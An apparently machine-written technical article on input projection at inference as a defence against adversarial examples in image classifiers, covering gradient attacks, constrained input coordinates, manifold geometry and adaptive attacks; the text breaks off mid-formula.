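# Input projection at inference as a defence against adversarial examples

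## Adversarial examples and inputs that never vary

Input projection is a defence for neural networks that classify images or other data. It applies when part of the input had the same value in every training example, such as a border pixel that was always black. An attacker can change the network's answer by changing that part, so the defender resets it to its training value just before the network processes the input. This takes almost no computation and does not change the network's weights. How much protection it gives depends on what the attacker knows about it.

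### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d is 3,072.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on an example, usually the cross-entropy loss L(x, y), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the input. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x,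 y), which contains one number for each input coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases.

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but is misclassified. "Close" means within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires x′ to be a legal input, which for images usually means that every value lies between 0 and 1.

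The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software typically rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 grey levels, about 3% of the range.

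An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each coordinate separately, so changing one pixel by the maximum doesn't reduce how far the others can move. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes. With an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, also common for CIFAR-10, an attacker can move one value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 grey levels each. If an input contains extra constant pixels, an ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker change each of them by the full amount in addition to the changes already allowed on the other pixels.

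In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how changes as small as 8 grey levels can matter, using a purely linear score in which the classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score shifts by ε · m · n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. Each contribution is tiny, but they all push the score in the same direction, and the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n becomes. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

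### From a single step to AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A deep network is not linear, but over short distances its loss is often close enough to linear that the gradient can play the part of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget, however small the gradient. The attack takes one gradient calculation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested it against Inception v3, a photograph classifier, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracy fell by half even at the smallest budgets tested, which began at 2 grey levels.

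Kurakin and colleagues also replaced the one long step with a series of short ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is a small step size. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point and so can follow the loss where it curves. Clip cuts every value back to within ε of its original and to the legal pixel range. In their experiments α was one grey level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 for a budget of 8. The iterative attacks fooled Inception more often than FGSM did and disturbed the pictures less.

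Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), has essentially the same update rule. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) says the practical difference is that PGD can start from a random position within the budget, and the attacker can restart it from many such positions. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

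PGD can do much worse than the best available attack. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to a badly chosen step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves them and resumes from the best point found so far. AutoAttack combines APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version that uses a different loss and targets particular wrong classes (APGD-T), and two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran this fixed set of attacks on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than reported.

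BIM, PGD and APGD are all iterative attacks, in that they take many small steps along the gradient of the loss.

The projection in PGD is easy to confuse with the one used as a defence. In PGD, the attacker clips the change after every move to stay within the budget around the original image. (For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shortens the change to length ε instead.) The defender projects only once, after the attacker has finished, and returns certain coordinates to their training values whatever the original image was. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the letter Π for both operations.

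### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so experimenters run particular attacks and measure the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. This is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on an image where PGD failed, but published tables commonly label it "robust accuracy".

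*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there at ε = 8/255 has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean inputs and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It belongs to a family of adversarially trained models, meaning models trained on attacked inputs. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best undefended model. If an input operation that takes little compute appears to do much better than 75% at the same ε, the attack used to test it deserves as much scrutiny as the defence.

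### Constrained and signal coordinates

A constrained coordinate is an input coordinate that held one fixed value in all the training data. A signal coordinate varies in the data and carries the content the classifier must recognise. The constraint set consists of all inputs whose constrained coordinates have their training values. If those values are all zero, the set is a linear subspace; otherwise it is a subspace shifted away from the origin. For example, if there are two coordinates and the second is always 0.5, the constraint set is a horizontal line at height 0.5.

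The projection Π moves an input to the constraint set. Where the constrained coordinates are single pixels, it does so by overwriting them:

Π(x)ᵢ = xᵢ if coordinate i is a signal coordinate
Π(x)ᵢ = cᵢ if coordinate i is constrained, with cᵢ its training value

Π leaves clean test images unchanged when they satisfy the same constraints as the training data, so the classifier's predictions and its clean accuracy stay the same.

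Constrained coordinates can arise by accident or from preprocessing. Carlini and Wagner (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that in MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, most pixels along the border are black in nearly every image. Bai and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the real ones.

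The constraint may instead lie along a direction that mixes many pixels, such as a low-variance principal component. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original variables with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) defines the first component as the weighted sum with the largest variance across the dataset, with the weights scaled to unit length so that the variance cannot grow without limit. The second has the largest variance among all such sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, and the component's variance is the matching eigenvalue. Dividing that eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's share of the total variance.

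One example is a set of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component, roughly the overall size of a tooth, accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and the second, an aspect of shape, for 16.7%. The remaining seven together account for less than 5%, so the first two components are enough to reconstruct all nine measurements of a tooth fairly well.

Image data can have a long tail of low-variance components, and a defender can treat these as constrained by resetting each one to its average. They fit the definition only approximately, because they still vary a little. Resetting them discards any information in that variation, so accuracy on clean images may fall. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a border pixel that is black in nearly every image.

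### Attackers who know and attackers who do not

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input. In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores the defence and picks δ within the budget to maximise L(x + δ, y), and the defender then applies Π to the result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence and picks δ to make L(Π(x + δ), y) large. An oblivious attacker can waste effort on coordinates that the defender will overwrite, while an adaptive attacker gets no gradient from those coordinates and concentrates on the rest.

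Carlini and Wagner drew the same distinction, under the names "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge", for programs that try to detect adversarial examples. They examined ten detection methods and found a way past all of them once the attacker took the method into account. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described a related failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker of useful gradients, so iterative attacks appeared to fail, but other techniques could still circumvent the defences.

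Testing a defence against an adaptive attack does not guarantee that it is robust either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. Many of those tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Their recommendation to attack the full system, including any preprocessing of the input if at all possible, applies directly to input projection.

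Before classifying an input, the defence of Bai and colleagues resets its constrained coordinates to their training values. They tested this reset, Π, against an oblivious attack, meaning one that does not differentiate through Π. If accuracy recovers in such a test, the reset may have removed the network's weakness, or it may only have stopped the particular attack they tried. Bai and colleagues present the result as a study of geometry and do not claim that the defence is undefeatable.

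## Why training leaves a network sensitive where the data never vary

An input coordinate that never varies can't help a network tell the classes apart, so ideally the network would learn to ignore it. But gradient descent changes a weight only when the change affects the loss on the training data, and the weight on a pixel that is always black doesn't affect that loss. The weight keeps its random initial value, which affects the network's output when an attacker brightens the pixel. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how large this weakness is in a small network.

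### Weights that training never changes

Their network takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. Neuron i forms a weighted sum of the input coordinates, wᵢ·x. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on; otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is the ReLU function. The network multiplies each neuron's output by uᵢ and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class, of which there are two. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random, and stays fixed, so training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ.

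Melamed and colleagues assume that all the training data lie in a linear subspace with d − ℓ of the input space's d dimensions, which leaves ℓ constrained directions in which the data never vary. In the simplest case, the last ℓ coordinates are zero in every training example. They reduce every other subspace to this case by rotating the axes, which makes no difference because the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Real images fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and the images still vary a little along the rest.

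The derivative of N(x) with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx when neuron i is active and zero when it is not. Every update to wᵢ is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and the last ℓ entries of such a sum are zero. So the last ℓ entries of wᵢ keep their initial values, however long training runs and whatever the labels are.

These leftover weights determine how the output responds when an attacker moves the constrained coordinates. Take any point x₀ on the subspace, and let k be the number of neurons active there. The gradient of N with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over those k neurons. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on the part of this gradient that lies in the constrained directions:

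length of the constrained part ≥ √(kℓ / 2md)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random initial weights. It depends on the fraction of neurons that are active (k/m) and the fraction of input directions that are constrained (ℓ/d). Each of the ℓ constrained entries of the gradient is a sum of k independent terms with variance 1/(md), so the squared length of this part of the gradient averages kℓ/(md). The extra factor of 2 in the bound allows for an unlucky draw of the weights.

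If half the neurons are active and half the directions are constrained, k = m/2 and ℓ = d/2, and the bound is √(1/8), or about 0.35. If N(x₀) is 1 and the output keeps falling at this rate as the attacker moves, a change of ℓ2 length 2.8 would bring it to zero. By comparison, a CIFAR-sized input with 1,536 signal coordinates, each about 1 in size, has a length of about 39. Melamed and colleagues offer this kind of estimate only informally, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves, which changes the gradient.

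The theorems concern ℓ2 perturbations, but the same random weights also allow a rough estimate of the effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation. In the CIFAR-sized example, a typical constrained entry of the gradient is about 0.01. Moving all 1,536 constrained coordinates by 8/255, each in its harmful direction, shifts the output by about 0.5. If d doubles and the two fractions stay the same, the shift grows by a factor of √2.

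### One direction for every input

Theorem 5.1 handles the switching neurons with an explicit perturbation. For a point with a positive output, the attacker adds the constrained part of wᵢ for each neuron with negative uᵢ, subtracts it for each neuron with positive uᵢ, and scales the sum. This raises the weighted sums of the neurons that lower the output and does not raise those of the neurons that increase it. With enough scaling, N drops below zero. For a point with a negative output, the attacker moves the input in the opposite direction.

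The line depends only on the network's weights, so a single universal direction can flip the label of any point on the subspace. Only the sign and the length of the change depend on the point. The length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weight opposes the current label. If the fractions k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed as the input grows, this bound stays in proportion to the output, while the length of a typical input grows like √d. In small cases the constants make the bound nearly useless. With k′/m at a quarter and ℓ/d at a half, the bound is 64 times the output, which for an output of 1 is longer than the 39-unit input in the example above.

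The theorem also applies only to narrow networks. Its construction works only if the constrained part of each neuron's weights overlaps much more with itself than with those of all the other neurons combined, and the proof ensures this by requiring ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For d = 3,072 and ℓ = 1,536, that allows at most five hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. Theorem 4.1 has no such condition, so for networks of practical width the argument relies on the gradient bound and on experiments.

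### Two remedies during training

Since the leftover weights keep their initial size, a defender can make them smaller by starting with smaller weights. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, then with the same probability as before, the constrained part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Reducing it to 1/(d√2) lowers the bound to at most 1/√d, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-sized input.

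The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, including those that the data never affect. With step size η, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ), so T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T. This can be slow. In one of the paper's small experiments, η was 0.02 and λ was 0.005, so the leftover weights halve about every 6,900 steps.

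To test the first remedy, Melamed and colleagues divided the initial first-layer weights of three-layer networks by various factors, then trained the networks on random points from a sphere occupying 28 of 784 dimensions and on MNIST projected onto 32 principal components. They ran PGD on 200 points in three ways: unrestricted, confined to the data subspace, and confined to the directions orthogonal to it. With smaller initial weights, the unrestricted and orthogonal attacks needed larger changes to the input. The smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, where training sets the weights.

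### Constants other than zero, and shared weights

When a constrained coordinate is always 0.5, training does change its weight, because the derivative with respect to that weight is 0.5 · uᵢ whenever neuron i is active. But the coordinate adds the same amount to the neuron's sum for every training example, so the weight acts as a bias, a fixed number that shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active. An attacker can move that point by changing the coordinate.

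When many coordinates are constant, training still leaves a neuron's weights unchanged in almost all of the constrained directions. Let c be the vector of the ℓ constant values. Every update to the neuron's weights on these coordinates is a multiple of c, so directions perpendicular to c receive no update. If all the constants are 0.5, one such direction raises one constant pixel and lowers another by the same amount. The data lie in a linear subspace with one more dimension than if the constants were all zero, so Theorem 4.1 applies with ℓ − 1 in place of ℓ. With 1,536 constant pixels, the difference is negligible.

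With a single constant coordinate, ℓ − 1 is zero and the theorem does not establish the weakness, but the weakness can still appear. Melamed and colleagues trained a network with 4,000 hidden neurons on a grid of 25 points in three-dimensional space, all at height 0.5. The decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, ended up a short vertical distance from the points. Both remedies moved the boundary further away.

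The argument fails for another reason in convolutional networks, which are common in image classification. These apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole image. A weight that multiplies a constant pixel in one place usually multiplies a signal pixel in another, so training changes it. The network can still be sensitive to the constant pixels. For example, a kernel that has learned to respond to edges will respond to an edge that an attacker draws among them. But the strength of that response depends on what the network learned from the signal pixels, and Theorem 4.1 gives no figure for it. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutions to future work. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training but not after.

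### Data on a curved surface

Researchers often picture natural images as lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The directions perpendicular to the surface at a point form the normal space there, and the dimension of that space is the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. A network can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify many points just off it, and a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to move an input off the surface.

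Their clearest test used two concentric circles, one for each class, with radii 1 and 3. They added more and more dimensions to the space, setting every added coordinate to zero throughout the data. The added coordinates are constrained in the strict sense, and the rest of the problem stayed the same. The trained networks became steadily less robust to FGSM and BIM as the number of added coordinates grew.

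A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, classified the same attacked inputs almost perfectly. A change in the constrained coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example, so it doesn't change which one is closest. The weakness therefore comes from how neural networks use these coordinates.

Training on attacked inputs did not remove this sensitivity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1 on a second synthetic dataset, two parallel planes. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and more easily at higher codimension. They argue that adversarial training covers only a ball around each training example, and that the share of the region near the surface these balls fill shrinks toward zero as codimension rises.

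They also measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the normal space of the circles. The share of perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal space was 88% at codimension 1, 97% at 10, 96% at 100 and 93% at 500. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve. A random direction falls within 10 degrees of the normal space 41% of the time at codimension 10, 92% at codimension 100 and practically always at codimension 500. At codimension 1 the random figure is only 11%, so the 88% does show a real preference. But there are no constrained coordinates at that codimension, and the normal direction runs straight from one circle towards the other, so the perturbations mostly point towards the other class.

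### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that the decision boundary moves in two phases during training. In a fast first phase, which they call clinging, the boundary moves very close to the image manifold. In a slower second phase, it develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the training examples of one class and just above those of the other. There are no training examples off the manifold, so the network's output can change steeply there without increasing the training loss, which lets a gently bent boundary separate neighbouring examples. An attacker then needs only a short step perpendicular to the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it does not point towards images of the other class.

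Experiments in two and three dimensions showed both phases in plots of the boundary. The boundary could not be plotted for CIFAR-10, so the only measurement was the average distance from test images to it. This distance fell quickly over the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which fits the clinging phase but does not show in which direction the boundary lies.

In the dimpled manifold model, training makes the output steep because steepness is useful, whereas in the two-layer network of Melamed and colleagues, the steepness comes from initial weights that training did not change. Their experiment with smaller initial weights supports the second explanation, at least for data in a flat subspace, because starting with smaller weights should have made less difference if training built up steepness whenever it was useful.

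Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks on and off the manifold for real images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, and ran ℓ2 PGD confined to the directions in which small changes to the code move the image. The last column of the table gives the figure to expect from a network equally sensitive in all directions. For such a network, an attack confined to a manifold with a fraction f of the dimensions can use only √f of the gradient's length, so it must go 1/√f times as far as an unconfined attack.

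| Dataset | Image dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected with equal sensitivity in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones. But only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the manifold than expected from the number of off-manifold directions. Of the other two networks, one was slightly less sensitive than expected and the other clearly less. Off-manifold attacks can dominate simply because most directions lead off the manifold.

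Other recent measurements suggest that counting directions is not enough. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary is close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. The study did not separate directions along the data from directions off it.

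*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a much more concentrated pattern of sensitivity. With 784-dimensional inputs, removing a particular seven-dimensional subspace from the perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing a random subspace of the same size eliminated almost none. If a network's sensitivity is that concentrated, whether resetting the constrained coordinates helps depends on whether they include those few directions, and a large ℓ does not guarantee that they do.

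### Larger inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the effect of input size on real images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026). They shrank three sets of high-resolution pictures (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, which changed the number of coordinates but kept the content the same. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, and measured the smallest distortion that let an attack succeed on 90% of correctly classified images. Between the smallest and largest sizes, that distortion for the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the AI-generated ones.

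The distortion measure is the mean squared change per coordinate, and the largest images have 39 times as many coordinates as the smallest. In total ℓ2 length, the change required to fool these most robust models instead grows with image size, from about 2.0 to about 5.2 on the food images. Larger images are thus easier to attack with changes too faint to see, but not with changes of a fixed total ℓ2 length.

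The study cannot isolate the effect of constrained coordinates, because the extra pixels in a larger photograph do vary, even if neighbouring pixels mostly vary together. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles test this effect more cleanly, though they are very artificial. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested the usual mathematical explanation, that in high dimensions nearly every point of a widely spread class must lie close to a boundary. They found that real image classes occupy a volume that shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows, so the assumption of wide spread fails. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

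### Attacks along the data

Constrained coordinates cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because attacks also succeed without leaving the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied both attacks that stay on the manifold and attacks that leave it. They built a synthetic dataset of letters, rotated, stretched and shifted in known ways, so that they knew its manifold exactly. Ordinary PGD perturbations left this manifold almost at right angles, and the point on it nearest to the perturbed image was almost always the original test image. On EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST, they noted that some background pixels are constant, so any perturbation that changes one produces an image that could not have come from the data.

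Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the few underlying numbers from which a generator produces an image, such as the rotation of a letter, rather than changing pixels directly. They found adversarial examples on all four of their datasets, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. For EMNIST, clothing and faces, the generator was a trained network, so some of these images may lie slightly off the true manifold, but this concern does not apply to the synthetic letters. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes on unseen data, which better generalisation would reduce.

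Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite an even starker case from Gilmer and colleagues, whose data lay on two concentric spheres and varied in all 500 input dimensions. The networks still had adversarial examples on the spheres.

A rival view is that many adversarial perturbations exploit real features of the data. Shamir and colleagues describe the main experiment behind this view, from the 2019 paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" by Ilyas and colleagues. In a simplified version with cats and guacamole, the experimenters trained one network normally, then used it to perturb every cat image until the network classified it as guacamole, and every guacamole image until the network classified it as a cat. They then trained a second network on only the perturbed images, with these visibly wrong labels. The second network still classified many unperturbed test images correctly.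 Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained what they call non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice.

Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. The perturbations shift the cat images to one side of the manifold and the guacamole images to the other. The second network fits its boundary between the shifted images, so it learns nearly the same boundary as the first. The researchers consider the two explanations compatible, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists both off-manifold inputs and non-robust features among the proposed causes.

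The difference between non-robust features and the sensitivity that training leaves where the data never vary matters for input projection. A pattern can predict the class only if it varies from one image to another, so a truly constant coordinate cannot carry a non-robust feature, and resetting it cannot remove one. Low-variance principal components are only roughly constant, so an attack confined to them may exploit either weakness.

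## What a projection removes and what an informed attacker can still do

Resetting the constrained coordinates undoes only the attacker's changes to those coordinates. Changes to the signal coordinates still reach the network, so the protection depends on how much harm those changes can do on their own.

### The projection as a formula

Where the constrained coordinates are single pixels, the projection is

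Π(x) = Mx + (I − M)c

The mask M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each signal coordinate and a 0 for each constrained one. I is the identity matrix, and c holds the training values of the constrained coordinates. Multiplying by M keeps the signal coordinates and sets the others to zero, and the second term fills in their training values. For example, if the second of two coordinates is always 0.5 in training, Π turns (0.3, 0.9) into (0.3, 0.5).

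If the constrained directions mix many coordinates and the constraint set is a linear subspace, the formula is

Π(x) = UUᵀx

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Uᵀx gives the position of x along each of these vectors, and multiplying by U turns the positions back into a full input. The result is the point of the subspace closest to x in ℓ2 distance. For principal components, the defender subtracts the average training input first and adds it back afterwards.

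A clean input x on the constraint set stays where it is, so Π(x) = x. With a perturbation δ added,

Π(x + δ) = M(x + δ) + (I − M)c = x + Mδ

and therefore f(Π(x + δ)) = f(x + Mδ), where f is the network. In the subspace form, UUᵀ takes the place of M. Only the signal part of the perturbation survives. A change to the constrained coordinates disappears however large it is, while a change to the signal coordinates passes through at full strength.

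If an attacker changes only the unconstrained coordinates, the resulting input already lies on the constraint set, so Π leaves it unchanged. More elaborate projections have the same limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image from a trained image generator. The generator could produce adversarial images, and even a perfect projection onto its outputs would leave those images unchanged.

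The formula also implies that, for images with inserted constant pixels, the network's output with Π in place depends only on the original pixels. The defended system is therefore another classifier of ordinary images, and an attacker can change the original pixels as freely as against any undefended classifier. The reset removes the extra weakness introduced by the inserted pixels, but any further robustness has to come from how the network responds to the original ones. If the system inserts the constant pixels after it receives an image, an attacker who can alter only the image cannot change them, so Π has nothing to remove.

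### The order of the three accuracies

An experimenter could measure three different things: robust accuracy without the projection, robust accuracy with it, and accuracy when an oblivious attack runs first and the defender then applies Π. For a mask, they always come in this order:

robust accuracy without Π ≤ robust accuracy with Π ≤ accuracy under an oblivious attack followed by Π

The first inequality holds because the defended system is robust on every image that the bare network classifies correctly under every allowed δ. For each such δ, the masked change Mδ is also allowed, because setting entries of δ to zero cannot increase any ℓp norm or push a pixel out of the legal range. The bare network is therefore correct at x + Mδ. The second inequality holds because robust accuracy with Π counts an image only if the defended system classifies it correctly under every allowed δ, including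 the one that the oblivious attack found.

The first gap is the real benefit of the defence, and the second is a measurement error. An experiment that attacks the network without Π and then tests the same attacked images with Π measures roughly the sum of the two gaps and cannot separate them.

Shamir and colleagues give an example in which the second gap is clearly large. They split PGD perturbations of typical test images into a part along the approximate data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone almost changed the predicted class, while the part along the manifold barely moved the network's outputs. Projecting onto the manifold would still not remove the danger, because their attacks confined to the manifold also succeeded, though with larger perturbations. The part of the PGD perturbation along the manifold already pointed in a meaningful direction. In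 one image it had begun to close up a handwritten 6 to make a 0, and an attacker who put the whole budget into that change would have got further.

The same caution applies to the seven-dimensional subspace. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* removed it from existing perturbations, and an attacker who knew about the removal could search the other 777 dimensions for a more effective one.

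The first inequality also requires clean inputs to lie on the constraint set. If they lie only near it, as when Π discards low-variance principal components, Π changes clean images too, and the inequality can fail.

### Projections that mix coordinates

For a projection onto a subspace, the first inequality holds under an ℓ2 budget because UUᵀδ is one leg of a right triangle with hypotenuse δ, so it can't be longer than δ. This ignores the legal pixel range, which a mixed projection can violate. Under an ℓ∞ budget the inequality can fail, because a projection that mixes coordinates can combine small changes in many of them into a larger change in one.

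A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the data lie on the line through the origin in the direction (2, 1), and the attacker adds (0.1, 0.1), which has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. The projection maps this change to the nearest point on the line, (0.12, 0.06). The ℓ2 length falls slightly, from 0.141 to 0.134, but the largest change to one coordinate grows from 0.1 to 0.12. Suppose also that the network gives the right answer at the origin as long as the first coordinate stays below 0.11. The attack then succeeds with the projection, although no attack with ε = 0.1 would succeed without it.

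The enlargement can be much greater in higher dimensions. For an input with d coordinates, the largest possible factor is (1 + √d)/2, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-sized input. A one-dimensional subspace nearly reaches this factor if its direction has half of its squared length on one pixel and the other half spread evenly over the rest. A budget of 8 grey levels could then change that pixel by about 226. Subspaces fitted to real images may have much smaller factors, but the defender has to check.

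The harm also depends on the classifier that follows the projection. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, worked out the exact answer for a linear one. A matrix W computes the principal components of x, and a weight vector u combines them into a score, u·Wx + b, whose sign gives the class. The vector Wᵀu then holds the total weight of each original pixel. If the score is m away from zero, no allowed change can alter the class as long as

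m > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget
m > ε‖Wᵀu‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget

The first norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the second is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The ℓ∞ case is the linear attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which every pixel contributes in proportion to the absolute value of its weight.

If a classifier of CIFAR-sized inputs has m = 1 and weights of Euclidean length 1, an ℓ2 attacker needs a change of length 1, however the weight is distributed. The change an ℓ∞ attacker needs does depend on the distribution. If all the weight is on one pixel value, the attacker has to change that value by 1, its entire range. If the weight is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the absolute weights sum to 55.4, and changing each value by 0.018, or 4.6 grey levels, is enough.

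Ordinary principal components usually give some weight to almost every pixel. Steunou and colleagues therefore recommend sparse principal components, each of which uses only a few pixels. In their tests on handwritten digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more slowly under attack with sparse components than with ordinary ones. They argue that sparsity reduces both norms. The argument works for ℓ∞ but is doubtful for ℓ2. Both kinds of component have unit length in their formulation, but ordinary components are also perpendicular to each other, so projecting onto them never lengthens an ℓ2 change. Sparse components need not be perpendicular, so they can lengthen it.

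A defender can use a projection's ∞→2 operator norm to convert an ℓ2 guarantee for the network behind the projection into an ℓ∞ guarantee, as Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) do in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*.

### The attack through the projection

An informed attacker treats Π as the first layer of the network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is

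M∇L(x + Mδ, y)

where ∇L is the network's ordinary gradient with respect to its input. PGD on the defended system under an ℓ∞ budget then repeats

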